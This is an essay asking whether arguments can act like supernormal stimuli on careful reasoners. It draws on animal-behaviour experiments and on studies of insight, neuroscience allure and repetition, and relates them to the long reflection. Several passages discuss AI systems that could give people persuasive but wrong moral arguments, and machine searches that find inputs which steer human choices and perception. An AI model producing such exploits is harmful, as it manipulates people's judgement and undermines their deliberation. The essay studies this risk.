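# Whether arguments can exploit careful reasoners as supernormal stimuli exploit instincts

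## What would it mean for an argument to be a supernormal stimulus?

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object for which the response evolved. For example, a bird may guard a large artificial egg instead of its own smaller egg. Preferring larger eggs is normally useful because a parent puts more resources into them. The preference does little harm in nature because the bird rarely meets a worthless object that looks like an egg but is far too big. An experimenter can build such an object, and the same preference can then lead the bird to neglect its own egg.

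Arguments may be able to exploit people in a similar way. A listener can seldom verify every step of a long argument, and so judges it partly by signs such as how clear it is, how much it explains and who else accepts it. If someone can strengthen those signs without improving the reasoning, the argument might persuade people more than a good one would. Hasty or frightened people are known to fall for bad arguments, but it is harder to say whether people who reason slowly, check each other's work and revisit their conclusions would do so too. They might be nearly immune, but they might also be vulnerable in their own way, because people who take arguments seriously are more likely to act on them.

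### Terms

A *cue* is a feature that usually accompanies something that matters, and that an animal or person uses to judge whether that thing is present. For example, redness is a cue for food, and clarity is a cue for understanding.

The *convincingness* of an argument is how strongly it persuades a given audience, so it can vary from one audience to another. Its *soundness* is how well it supports its conclusion, whoever hears it. Logicians call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true, but here soundness is a matter of degree, so a reasonable case from incomplete evidence can be fairly sound.

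An *exploit* is an argument that convinces because of how its audience judges arguments, not because its premises support its conclusion. The word comes from computer security, where it means an input that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. An exploit can have a true conclusion, as when a slick proof with a hidden error happens to "prove" a real theorem. And not every argument for a falsehood is an exploit. A doctor who reasons well from a misleading test result reaches a wrong diagnosis, even though nothing is wrong with how the doctor judges arguments.

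*Argument space* is the set of all arguments that anyone could put to a reasoner, including those nobody has thought of yet. Humans have encountered only a small part of it, and their habits of judgement developed in response to that part. How well those habits work on arguments outside it is an open question.

*Deliberation* is slow reasoning, alone or with others, in which people can check steps and revisit conclusions. A jury's discussion and a decade of work on a philosophical problem both count, but a sales call does not.

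### Who raised the worry

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), which made the idea of superstimuli familiar among writers on AI risk, is about candy bars, advertising and video games, not arguments. Taste evolved as a signal of healthy food, but a manufacturer can design a candy bar that triggers this signal more strongly than anything a hunter-gatherer ever ate. The candy bar is then "an impossibly distant outlier on the old ancestral graphs". The manufacturer has less incentive to make it healthy, because customers cannot taste health. Competition keeps this process going even after it starts to hurt customers. In Yudkowsky's invented example, a games company that makes its product 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers. The mechanism does not depend on those figures or on anyone wanting to harm customers.

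Yudkowsky writes that abstract thought gives people an unusual ability to see that a tempting thing is, in this case, bad for them. He adds that this ability has limits, and that the same faculty also invents exceptions that do not exist, such as ancestor spirits who forbid people to eat perfectly good rabbits. Reasoning is separate from the appetite for a candy bar and can sometimes overrule it. An argument that worked as a supernormal stimulus would act on the reasoning itself, and it is not obvious what could overrule it then.

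Readers who commented on the essay sensibly objected that people who know a weakness can plan around it. Someone who finds candy bars too tempting can work in a building without a vending machine, and one reader had never bought World of Warcraft for fear of becoming addicted. But this defence requires a person to recognise the temptation in advance. Someone persuaded by an exploit will usually think they have learned something, and few people want to avoid learning things. A person could still resolve beforehand never to act on certain kinds of argument, however good they seem, but they would then also fail to act on any good arguments of that kind.

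Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, extended the worry to human values. Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai suggested that human values may have the same weakness, so that even a well-meaning AI system could give people moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reached a related conclusion by studying propaganda and bureaucracy. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen argues that people treat the feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough, so a manipulator who can exaggerate that feeling can end an inquiry before its flaws come to light.

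### The long reflection

This would matter most during the *long reflection*, a period in which a secure humanity works out what it values before it takes irreversible steps. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed the idea. In Ord's book *The Precipice*, it is the middle phase of a three-part strategy, as *What is existential security* explains. Humanity would first reach a state in which the risk of its own destruction is low and stays low, then reflect, and only then set about achieving its potential. Estimates of how long the reflection should take range from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*. MacAskill has since placed the proposal within a broader one. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, and treats the long reflection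 as one form it could take.

A bad argument in an ordinary dispute can do great damage, but later generations can usually repeal the law or abandon the doctrine. The conclusions of a long reflection may guide irreversible choices, such as what to do with the resources of other star systems. Errors in these conclusions would also be hard to notice because, as Nguyen points out, mistaken moral reasoning produces no failure as obvious as the collapse of a badly designed bridge. A society could build on a false view of what is valuable for a thousand years without any visible sign of the mistake.

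One condition that Forethought lists as helping a society steer towards a good future is deliberation designed so that "better arguments and ideas win out over time". More convincing arguments will tend to win almost any open debate, because winning mostly means convincing people. Whether better arguments win depends on how closely convincingness tracks soundness among the arguments people hear, and in an exploit it no longer does. From here on, *capture* means that a population has adopted a conclusion because of an exploit.

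The *Long Reflection Reading List* includes several opponents of the long reflection, among them Dai and the economist Robin Hanson, who called it a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. But the worry about exploits doesn't depend on the proposal being wise or likely to happen, because any society that argues about its values before an irreversible step faces a version of the same problem.

### Four conditions for the analogy

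Four things have to be true for the comparison between a fake egg and an argument to hold.

1. *People judge arguments by cues.* If careful reasoners could perceive directly how well premises support a conclusion, there would be nothing to exaggerate. Checking a short proof line by line comes close to this. Weighing a book-length case about what makes a life go well does not, and most arguments about values look more like the book than the proof.

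2. *The cues can go beyond their usual range and keep their pull.* Relying on cues is not in itself a weakness. A bird that lost interest in eggs above a certain size would be safe from the experimenter's model. A listener who becomes suspicious when an explanation is too neat has the same kind of protection, and some people do react that way. The analogy needs the response to hold steady or grow in the region where the cue no longer tells the listener anything about soundness.

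3. *Someone or something can find the arguments that do this.* Argument space may contain exploits that no one will ever stumble on. A manipulator might search for them deliberately. Competition among ideas might also turn them up with no one intending it, as the market did with candy bars, and so might software that tries out arguments in large numbers. The last possibility is no longer remote: Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans on policy questions and charitable giving. Such a result shows a growing ability to find convincing arguments. It leaves open whether the arguments were exploits, because a speaker with more facts and better reasons also persuades more people.

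4. *Checking does not undo the effect in time.* Deliberation gives people the chance to find a mistake and reverse it. A false belief that lasts three centuries in a reflection of ten thousand years may do no lasting harm. The same belief could be ruinous if it took hold shortly before a decision that no one could reverse. The speed of correction therefore matters as much as whether correction comes at all, and it would slow down badly if an exploit also changed the standards by which people check.

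Candy bars meet all four conditions. Sweetness is a cue, concentrated sugar exceeds anything in the ancestral diet without losing its appeal, companies search for the products that sell, and knowing about nutrition does not stop most people from eating candy. It is much less clear whether arguments meet the conditions, and the answers could differ by kind of argument or audience. If arguments fail any one condition outright, the analogy fails. Later sections cover the evidence on each condition.

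### Three claims of different strength

Discussions of this subject often confuse three claims. The weakest, which hardly anyone disputes, is that some false arguments persuade some people. Fraud and cults provide many examples. A stronger claim is that some false arguments persuade most people even after careful thought. The strongest is that some false arguments persuade nearly everyone permanently.

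Evidence for the weakest claim is little support for the other two. The online essay *Levels of superpersuasion* grades how persuasive an AI system might become. One level is the "charismatic leader", who is about as effective as the most persuasive people in history and can lead others to devote their lives to a cause they would never have chosen. The essay's reason for thinking an AI system could reach that level is that human beings already have, "at least in some people, in some places, some of the time". Those qualifications separate the weakest claim from the stronger ones. The essay also raises the possibility that most everyday persuasion relies on things other than argument. A car salesman can offer a ride in the car, and an employer can offer money and status. If an inducement changed someone's mind, the change is little evidence of an exploit, because the person may have seen that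 the argument was weak and wanted the job.

The middle claim is about deliberation, so a study that measures opinions right after a conversation cannot settle it. Researchers would need to measure opinions after people have had time to reflect, hear the reply, and discuss the argument with others who are looking for mistakes. They would also need arguments known to be bad, which are hard to find on questions of value.

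Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the strongest claim as a possibility in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether future people would come to agree about ethics. They suggest that some ideas might be so potent that merely considering one makes a person highly likely to adopt it. Such ideas might also discourage further change, so that nobody who adopts one can give it up, "like epistemic black holes". A footnote in the essay's crosspost cites the philosopher Maarten Boudry's 2023 work on self-sealing belief systems, in which every objection counts as further support. Moorhouse and MacAskill are discussing non-moral beliefs here, and they raise the possibility in a sentence or two without arguing that it is likely.

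The same essay also gives a reason to doubt it. People often stay unmoved even by arguments that would change their minds after enough reflection. Its example is explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that captured nearly everyone would have to overcome this indifference as well as people's judgement. It is uncertain how reassuring this is, because indifference protects people who are busy with other things, while the participants in a long reflection would largely be people who had set aside time to listen and were prepared to change their minds.

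A long reflection could be in danger even if the strongest claim is false. An exploit would only have to persuade the people who make the decision, or a majority of them where a majority decides, and only until they act. If the act is irreversible, they could not undo it by changing their minds later. The weakest claim is not enough to establish the danger, because these people would have thought carefully and had others check their reasoning.

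## Why do exaggerated cues work on perception and reward?

Whether arguments could exploit careful reasoners depends partly on why exaggerated cues work. The clearest evidence comes from birds and fish, because an experimenter can build a physical model, change one feature and count how often an animal responds. Nobody can so cleanly isolate the effect of one part of a theory about what makes life go well.

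### Responding to a few features

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen argued that instinctive behaviour depends on only a few cues, or features of a situation. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called these cues "sign stimuli". For example, a male stickleback in spring attacks other males that enter its territory, and these males have red bellies. When Tinbergen and his colleagues placed models in more than 20 territories, the fish attacked crude models with red undersides much more fiercely than realistic models without red. Robins likewise attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

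An animal can fall for a fake even when its eyes give it all the information it needs to recognise one. Male grayling butterflies chase paper butterflies of any colour as eagerly as they chase passing females, so Tinbergen long believed the species was colour-blind. But the same butterflies strongly prefer yellow and blue when they look for flowers. They can see colour but don't use it when chasing females.

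Tinbergen also described how cues combine. A male grayling responds most to a model that is dark, flutters and passes close by. A white model that glides attracts few males, and painting it dark improves it as much as making it flutter. Tinbergen compared this to a reservoir that every cue pours into, where only the level matters. If cues add up this way, more of one cue can make up for the lack of another in a fake.

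Some cues, however, depend on relative size. Young thrushes beg towards their parent's head, which they identify partly by its size relative to the body. When Tinbergen and a colleague attached two model heads to a 4 cm body, the nestlings begged at the 1 cm head and ignored the 3 cm one. On an 8 cm body they chose the larger head, so enlarging the head alone would not have produced a supernormal stimulus.

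### The herring gull experiment and its correction

Tinbergen's best-known experiment was on herring gull chicks, which beg by pecking at the red patch on their parent's yellow beak. In 1947 he showed chicks cardboard gull heads whose beaks had patches of different colours in different positions, and counted the pecks. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

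Tinbergen blamed a mistake in the experiment's design. The chicks had seen the red-patched model more often than any other, so they might have lost interest in it, and he later adjusted the figures to allow for this. His later accounts differed even more from what he had done. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, compared these publications with a summary of the original data that survives there. He found large discrepancies in when and how the experiment took place and what it showed. *Taking science on faith* (2009), a blog post, quotes a news report in *Nature* that compared the work to "an anecdote that became slightly more legendary each time its author retold the story". Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate, reproduces the abstract of his study and recalls that his students suggested running the experiment again.

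The repeat mostly supported Tinbergen's guess. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) first showed chicks the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, and red again failed to come first. They then showed every model equally often, which Tinbergen had described but never done. This time red came first, and the other models kept their order. Tinbergen had reported this result without having obtained it.

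The correction does not undermine the idea of a supernormal stimulus, because real parents have a red patch. The evidence for supernormality in gull chicks comes from a different experiment, which Tinbergen published with A. C. Perdeck in 1950. The model that drew the most pecks in that study was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked very little like a gull.

### Testing the red rod

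Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test statistically whether chicks preferred the rod. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this in a closely related species. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks pecked the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, and a flat card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. In another, the averages were 20.9 and 10.4.

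A further experiment gave 22.0 pecks for the rod and 20.1 for the head, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rod had not become less attractive, but the chicks pecked far more at the ordinary head. Most of the other models in that experiment had at least three of the rod's four features (rings, red colour, length and thinness), and Ross-Smith suggests that so many attractive objects may have raised the chicks' pecking in general. The effect is therefore real in this species, but its size depends on what else the animal has been shown.

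Ross-Smith also added the features to the model head one at a time. White rings raised the number of pecks from 10.4 to 17.1, and red colour raised it to 13.9. Extra length (11.1) and thinness (10.5) made almost no difference. The four gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's full advantage of 10.5, which fits Tinbergen's reservoir picture. Herring gull chicks may weigh the features differently. Hailman notes in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* that Tinbergen and Perdeck got more responses to a very long, thin bill than to a normal one.

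The rings' strong effect is surprising because the adult's beak has none. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rings added contrast, and that the rod resembled the beak as a crouching chick would see it from below. Ross-Smith tested the second idea with a model of the beak's underside, which attracted 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary side view. The rod may instead look like food. Worms and small fish can be long, reddish and striped, and chicks in Ross-Smith's feeding tests chose items that shared some of the rod's features. Earlier researchers had noticed that chicks called to model heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking hard at rods, as if they took the rod for food rather than a parent. Ross-Smith also could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is built.

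On either of the last two accounts, "exaggerated beak" describes the rod poorly. Biologists call a preference hidden if it shows only when an animal meets something that triggers it. Females of one South American frog species prefer mating calls that end with an extra sound, though males of their species never make it. Someone who had studied only the beaks of adult gulls could not have predicted the effect of the white rings without trying them. If people's judgement of arguments also contains hidden preferences, a list of known cues such as clarity will miss some exploits, and a searcher who tries many arguments may find them before anyone can explain why they work.

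Even the rod could be exaggerated too far. Ross-Smith tested diameters from 1 to 12 mm, and pecking was highest at about 3 to 4.5 mm. Rings 2 to 3 mm wide also tended to draw the most pecking.

### Eggs

Gulls also respond strongly to eggs, and if an egg lies outside the nest, they roll it back in. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen, made about 200 fake eggs and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, no bird tried to retrieve a flat egg, and square ones were unpopular. But gulls did all they could to retrieve big objects with rounded corners.

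Baerends and R. H. Drent went on to study the question over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to the French overview *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. They let gulls choose between pairs of dummy eggs, which shows more precisely which features matter. Herring gulls retrieved green dummies more readily than brown ones, though brown is closer to their eggs' usual colour, and they favoured dense, dark speckling. The museum's account is therefore too simple in saying that gulls care little about colour or spots. Size, colour and speckling each strengthened the response, much as the rod's features did for chicks.

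### Why the preference does not stop at the natural range

Suppose a bird's real eggs are between 6 and 8 cm long, and the larger ones are healthier. A bird could follow the rule "prefer the larger egg" or the rule "prefer the larger egg, but ignore anything over 9 cm". Both rules lead to the same choices among real eggs, so birds that follow them raise the same number of chicks. Natural selection cannot favour the safer rule until eggs longer than 9 cm turn up.

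Learning can create the same kind of problem, because an animal has to extend what it learns from past examples to new ones, which psychologists call *generalisation*. When an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, it often responds most strongly to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one. This effect is called *peak shift*, and Ross-Smith traces it to work by H. M. Hanson in 1959.

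A calculation with invented numbers shows how peak shift can arise. An experimenter rewards a bird for pecking a disc 10 cm wide and never rewards it for pecking one 8 cm wide. The bird acquires a tendency to peck, strongest at 10 cm, and a weaker tendency to hold back, strongest at 8 cm. Each tendency fades gradually as the disc's width moves away from the width where it is strongest. For a disc *x* cm wide, suppose the tendency to peck is 100 × e^(−(x − 10)²/8) and the tendency to hold back is 60 × e^(−(x − 8)²/8). The bird's response is the tendency to peck minus the tendency to hold back.

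| Width of disc (cm) | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 9 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 11 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 12 | 61 | 8 | 53 |

The bird responds more to the 11 cm disc than to the 10 cm disc, although it has never been rewarded for pecking at 11 cm. Its tendency to peck is slightly weaker at 11 cm than at 10 cm, but its tendency to hold back has dropped by more. The response peaks at about 10.7 cm. If the unrewarded disc had been 6 cm wide, the peak would have been at about 10.3 cm, so in this example training on a finer distinction moves the peak further from the rewarded size.

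The shift in this example is small, and the response soon falls away, but not all cues behave like this. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans, and found two main patterns. Responses follow a bell-shaped curve that peaks near the familiar stimulus when a change rearranges the stimulus without making it stronger. If the change makes the stimulus more intense, as when a sound gets louder, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli get a much stronger response than familiar ones.

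Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, and the patterns were largely the same for learned and inherited responses. This makes it more plausible that human habits of judgement, which are mostly learned, could have the same weakness, but it does not show how severe the weakness would be for arguments. If the feeling that an explanation is clear works like loudness, a manipulator could gain a great deal by exaggerating it, but if it follows the bell-shaped curve, exaggeration would soon stop helping.

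### How animals come to resist

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, which raise its young. Ross-Smith gives the cuckoo chick as a natural example of a supernormal stimulus, because its large, colourful mouth and intense calls stimulate the host parents more than their own chicks do. She also cites one study that contradicts this.

Many hosts have evolved an earlier defence. They inspect their eggs and throw out any that look wrong, or abandon the nest. A pair that accepts a cuckoo's egg usually loses its whole brood, so where cuckoos are common, birds that check their eggs leave more descendants. Cuckoos have in turn evolved eggs that look more like their hosts' eggs, which makes checking harder.

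Checking can also do harm, since a suspicious bird sometimes throws out its own egg. Where cuckoos are rare, these mistakes can lose more offspring than cuckoos would, and selection may favour birds that accept any egg. The defence can also be very narrow. Some hosts that are good at rejecting cuckoo eggs will still feed a cuckoo chick.

An animal can also learn to resist within its own lifetime. In one cichlid species that Tinbergen discusses, a male raised alone would court a silvery ball, but males raised with other fish never courted any model, however accurate. Experience did not make them more selective about fighting, though, and they still attacked crude dummies of rival males. Gull chicks seem to learn in a similar way, as older chicks that had lived with their parents responded less to flat card heads and more to realistic ones.

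An animal can lose interest in a cue without learning to tell real from fake. The chicks in ten Cate's repeat pecked less at the red patch after seeing it too often, even though red was the correct cue. People who hear too many clever arguments may likewise tire of all of them, including the good ones.

### People and food

Food is the most familiar human comparison. In a trial published in 2019 by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, volunteers lived in a clinic and ate as much as they liked, spending one period on ultra-processed food and another on minimally processed food. The researchers matched the meals offered for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. People ate considerably more and gained weight on the ultra-processed diet, and they lost weight on the other.

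The trial is good evidence that the kind of food on offer can make people overeat even when its listed nutrients are the same. It is weaker evidence that exaggerated cues are the cause. The diets differed in several ways, including texture and how quickly people ate, and the volunteers rated them about equally pleasant. If an exaggerated taste had caused the overeating, people would probably have liked the ultra-processed food more. The volunteers were also not asked to resist, so the trial shows how people eat when they follow their appetite. It provides little evidence about how well someone who knew the result and wanted to eat less could do so.

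### Searching for weaknesses by machine

Tinbergen found the red rod by testing models by hand, one at a time. A computer can search much faster if it has something to test candidates on. Ross-Smith describes early work of this kind from the 1990s, in which biologists used simple neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to stand in for an animal that recognises signals. Signals that evolved to suit these networks took on supernormal features that served no purpose, because selection favoured signals that matched preferences nobody had built into the networks.

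Later researchers applied this kind of search to people. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple games, then trained a second program to manipulate the imitation. In one game, players repeatedly picked one of two options, and the program decided when each would give a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to each option, but by timing them well it still steered real players towards the option the researchers had chosen. The players were learning sensibly from their results, and the program exploited how they learned.

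Other groups studied vision. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) made small changes to photographs to fool several image-recognition networks, then showed the photographs to people for a fraction of a second. The changes made people more likely to make the same mistakes. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found a slight bias even when people could look for as long as they wanted. When asked, for instance, which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered towards that category more often than chance. Guy Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found larger effects using networks trained to withstand such tampering. Changes generated with these networks could lead people to report a category that the researchers had picked in advance.

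These results are several years old and came from systems far weaker than those of 2026, so they probably understate what a search could find today. But they concern quick judgements about pictures and small rewards. Looking at a picture for longer also doesn't check it against other evidence. A viewer could easily have corrected the mistake by comparing the picture with the original photograph or asking a friend who had seen the object.

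Three things made the search easier in nearly all these cases. The target's way of judging stayed much the same during the search, so a trick that worked once would work again. The searcher quickly found out what worked, by counting pecks or by testing thousands of attempts on a network. And the target could do little to verify what it saw, because a gull chick could not check whether a red rod would feed it, and the people in the picture experiments had only the picture.

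Someone searching for arguments that exploit readers would often lack these advantages. Readers who discover that an argument misled them can change how they judge the next one. They can also put an argument down, look up its sources and ask an opponent what is wrong with it. Feedback is quick if the searcher's aim is to win a vote tomorrow, but very slow if the aim is to create a belief that survives decades of criticism. The searcher could get around the slow feedback by practising on a program that imitates careful readers, as Dezfouli and his colleagues did with their players, provided the program makes the same mistakes as the readers.

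## Do people judge arguments by cues that can be exaggerated?

If Nguyen is right that people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have thought enough, they judge arguments by a cue that someone else could strengthen. Nguyen says this hypothesis needs more testing, and clarity is probably not the only signal people use.

### The pleasure of an explanation

The psychologist Alison Gopnik had already explained why the feeling might be so strong. Gopnik's 1998 paper *Explanation as Orgasm* argued that people have a drive to find causes, much like the drive to have sex. A review of the book *Explanation and Cognition* summarises the analogy by saying that explanation is to theory formation as orgasm is to reproduction. People look for explanations because finding one is rewarding, and this leads to better theories of the world, just as the reward of sex leads animals to reproduce. The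 blog post *Explanations as orgasms*, from Cognition and Culture, describes two feelings, the "hmm" of curiosity that starts a search and the "aha" of pleasure that ends it. The post questions Gopnik's wider theory that young children learn as scientists do, but agrees that psychologists have neglected these feelings.

If Gopnik is right, people can enjoy an explanation that teaches them nothing, just as they can enjoy sex without having children.

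Nguyen describes how someone might produce that enjoyment on purpose. A person who understands a subject can sort new cases quickly, see how facts connect, and explain them to others. A manipulator would therefore design a set of ideas that makes all of this feel easy. The ideas can have flaws that a full inspection would reveal, because they only have to satisfy people until they stop looking. A manipulator can also leave out awkward facts that an honest theorist has to account for.

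Conspiracy theories are one of Nguyen's examples. The flat-earth film-maker Mark Sargent told CNN, "You feel like you've got a better handle on life and the universe." Another example involves no manipulator. A university where Nguyen once worked made departments enter students' test scores into a database, which linked the scores to "learning outcomes" and then to the university's core values. A good result on a multiple-choice test could count as evidence of moral reflection. Staff could see how each class supported the whole, and every calculation could be correct. But the system relied on the weak assumption that such a test measures moral reflection, and its neatness discouraged people from asking about that assumption.

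Nguyen's hypothesis is about quick, everyday decisions. The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by their predictions. Nguyen accepts that this may be the right approach for projects that span generations, such as science and philosophy. A long reflection would be such a project, but Trout's test would be of limited use there. A theory about what is worth wanting makes few testable predictions.

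### Insight from an unrelated puzzle

An experimenter testing whether the feeling of insight changes what people believe has to produce the feeling without supplying a reason. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, did this with anagrams. They showed 300 people statements with a scrambled word, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, reports that half of the 26 statements were false, and that people had 20 seconds to solve each anagram, solved about 60% of them, and reported an "aha" moment on 39% of trials.

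People rated a statement as truer if they had solved an anagram in it, even when the statement was false. The effect was largest when they had also felt an aha moment (*d* = 0.63). *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

In a follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) used claims that are hard to prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They ran the experiment on 1,500 people and then repeated it on another 1,500. On a 12-point scale, claims that came with an aha moment scored 7.2 on average and the others 6.4. In the repeat, the averages were 7.3 and 6.5. The effect appeared both times but was smaller than in the earlier work, with a *d* of about 0.24.

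The researchers could not choose who would have an aha moment, so the belief might have caused the feeling. Someone who already doubts free will may find the word "illusion" more easily. The researchers point out that the most popular claims produced aha moments about as often as the least popular. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out for individuals.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it randomly assigned people to different tasks. Those who solved an anagram inside each claim rated the claims 6.9 on average, while those who rated all the claims before seeing any anagrams gave them 5.9. But even claims with unsolved anagrams scored 6.7, so much of the increase must come from something other than insight. Perhaps working on a sentence is enough to make it more believable.

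Another group solved each anagram on its own and saw the claim ten seconds later. For them, aha moments made no difference. This means that the feeling of insight has to arrive together with the claim, as it does when a reader finally sees how an argument fits together. It doesn't mean that the extra belief wears off in ten seconds, since this group felt the insight before reading the claim.

An aha moment is usually a sign that an answer is right. In both of these later experiments, people who had one were more likely to have found the right word. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues produced aha moments for wrong answers by getting people to think about a topic and then showing them anagrams that looked like words related to it. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, which is a problem for the analogy because gulls preferred the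 fake egg to the real one. In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found that detailed warnings made false insights less common but did not prevent them.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Other researchers have studied explanations, which are closer to arguments than single claims are. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions also said that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

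The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made the novices and students more satisfied with the bad explanations, so taking the class did not prevent the effect. It did not make the experts more satisfied with the bad explanations, and it made them less satisfied with the good ones.

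*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a real but mild effect. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. An exploit has to convince people, so the studies that measured satisfaction probably overstate the danger. Pictures of brains have even less effect. An early study found that they make a text more credible, but *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated it in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found almost no effect.

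Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, report two more tests. Between 2008 and 2022, each of 887 German science students rated one explanation of the finding about shared knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. The bad explanation scored close to zero with or without it.

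The second test was an online study of 430 people, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But Väth and colleagues found no clear sign that experts were better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones, which only restated the finding, averaged 0.20. Even some experienced academics gave restatements the highest rating.

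Irrelevant neuroscience doesn't seem to make explanations more satisfying by making them clearer. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people, in which jargon could make explanations more satisfying but harder to understand. Readers assumed that the technical terms filled gaps they could not fill themselves. Trusting experts in this way is often sensible, but it can lead readers to stop asking questions because somebody else seems to understand the explanation. This differs from the weakness Nguyen describes, in which readers stop because everything seems clear to them.

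### Repetition

People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

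The usual explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which people take something in. A second reading is easier than the first, and people mistake the ease for a sign of truth.

Knowing the right answer does not always protect people from the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement, such as one that called a Scotsman's pleated skirt a sari, raised its truth rating even among people who knew the correct answer. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes the model that Fazio's team proposed, in which people judge a statement by its fluency, or how easily it comes to them, and consult what they know only if fluency gives no answer. However, a higher rating is not the same as belief, since someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" still thinks the statement is false.

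The studies of insight, neuroscience and repetition make it very likely that people judge claims partly by cues unrelated to the evidence. We can learn much less from them about exaggeration, because most compared an ordinary amount of a cue with none, whereas Tinbergen's red rod went far beyond anything in nature. They also used single sentences or short paragraphs, and participants usually gave a rating within minutes and had little reason to check. Someone who studies an argument for days has many more chances to notice that a sentence about the frontal lobe explains nothing.

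### Cues that usually work

One objection is that these habits are sensible. As Nguyen explains, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach showed mathematically that fluency is a good guide to truth when most of the statements people encounter are true. Suppose half of the 1,000 possible statements about a topic are true. A woman has heard 250 of them from friends who are usually right, and 200 of those were true. Then a propagandist exposes her to 250 more that are false, so only 200 of the 500 statements she has heard are true.

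| Statements | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, before the propaganda | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, before the propaganda | 300 | 450 | 40% |
| Familiar, after the propaganda | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Unfamiliar, after the propaganda | 300 | 200 | 60% |

At first she does well to trust what sounds familiar. After the propaganda, the same habit makes her wrong more often than right.

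The objection is correct about ordinary life, but it does not count against the analogy, because a supernormal stimulus requires a cue that usually works, as egg size does for gulls. Nor could people easily give up such cues. In a later paper, Nguyen argues that beings with limited time must take mental shortcuts and trust one another, and so can never be completely secure.

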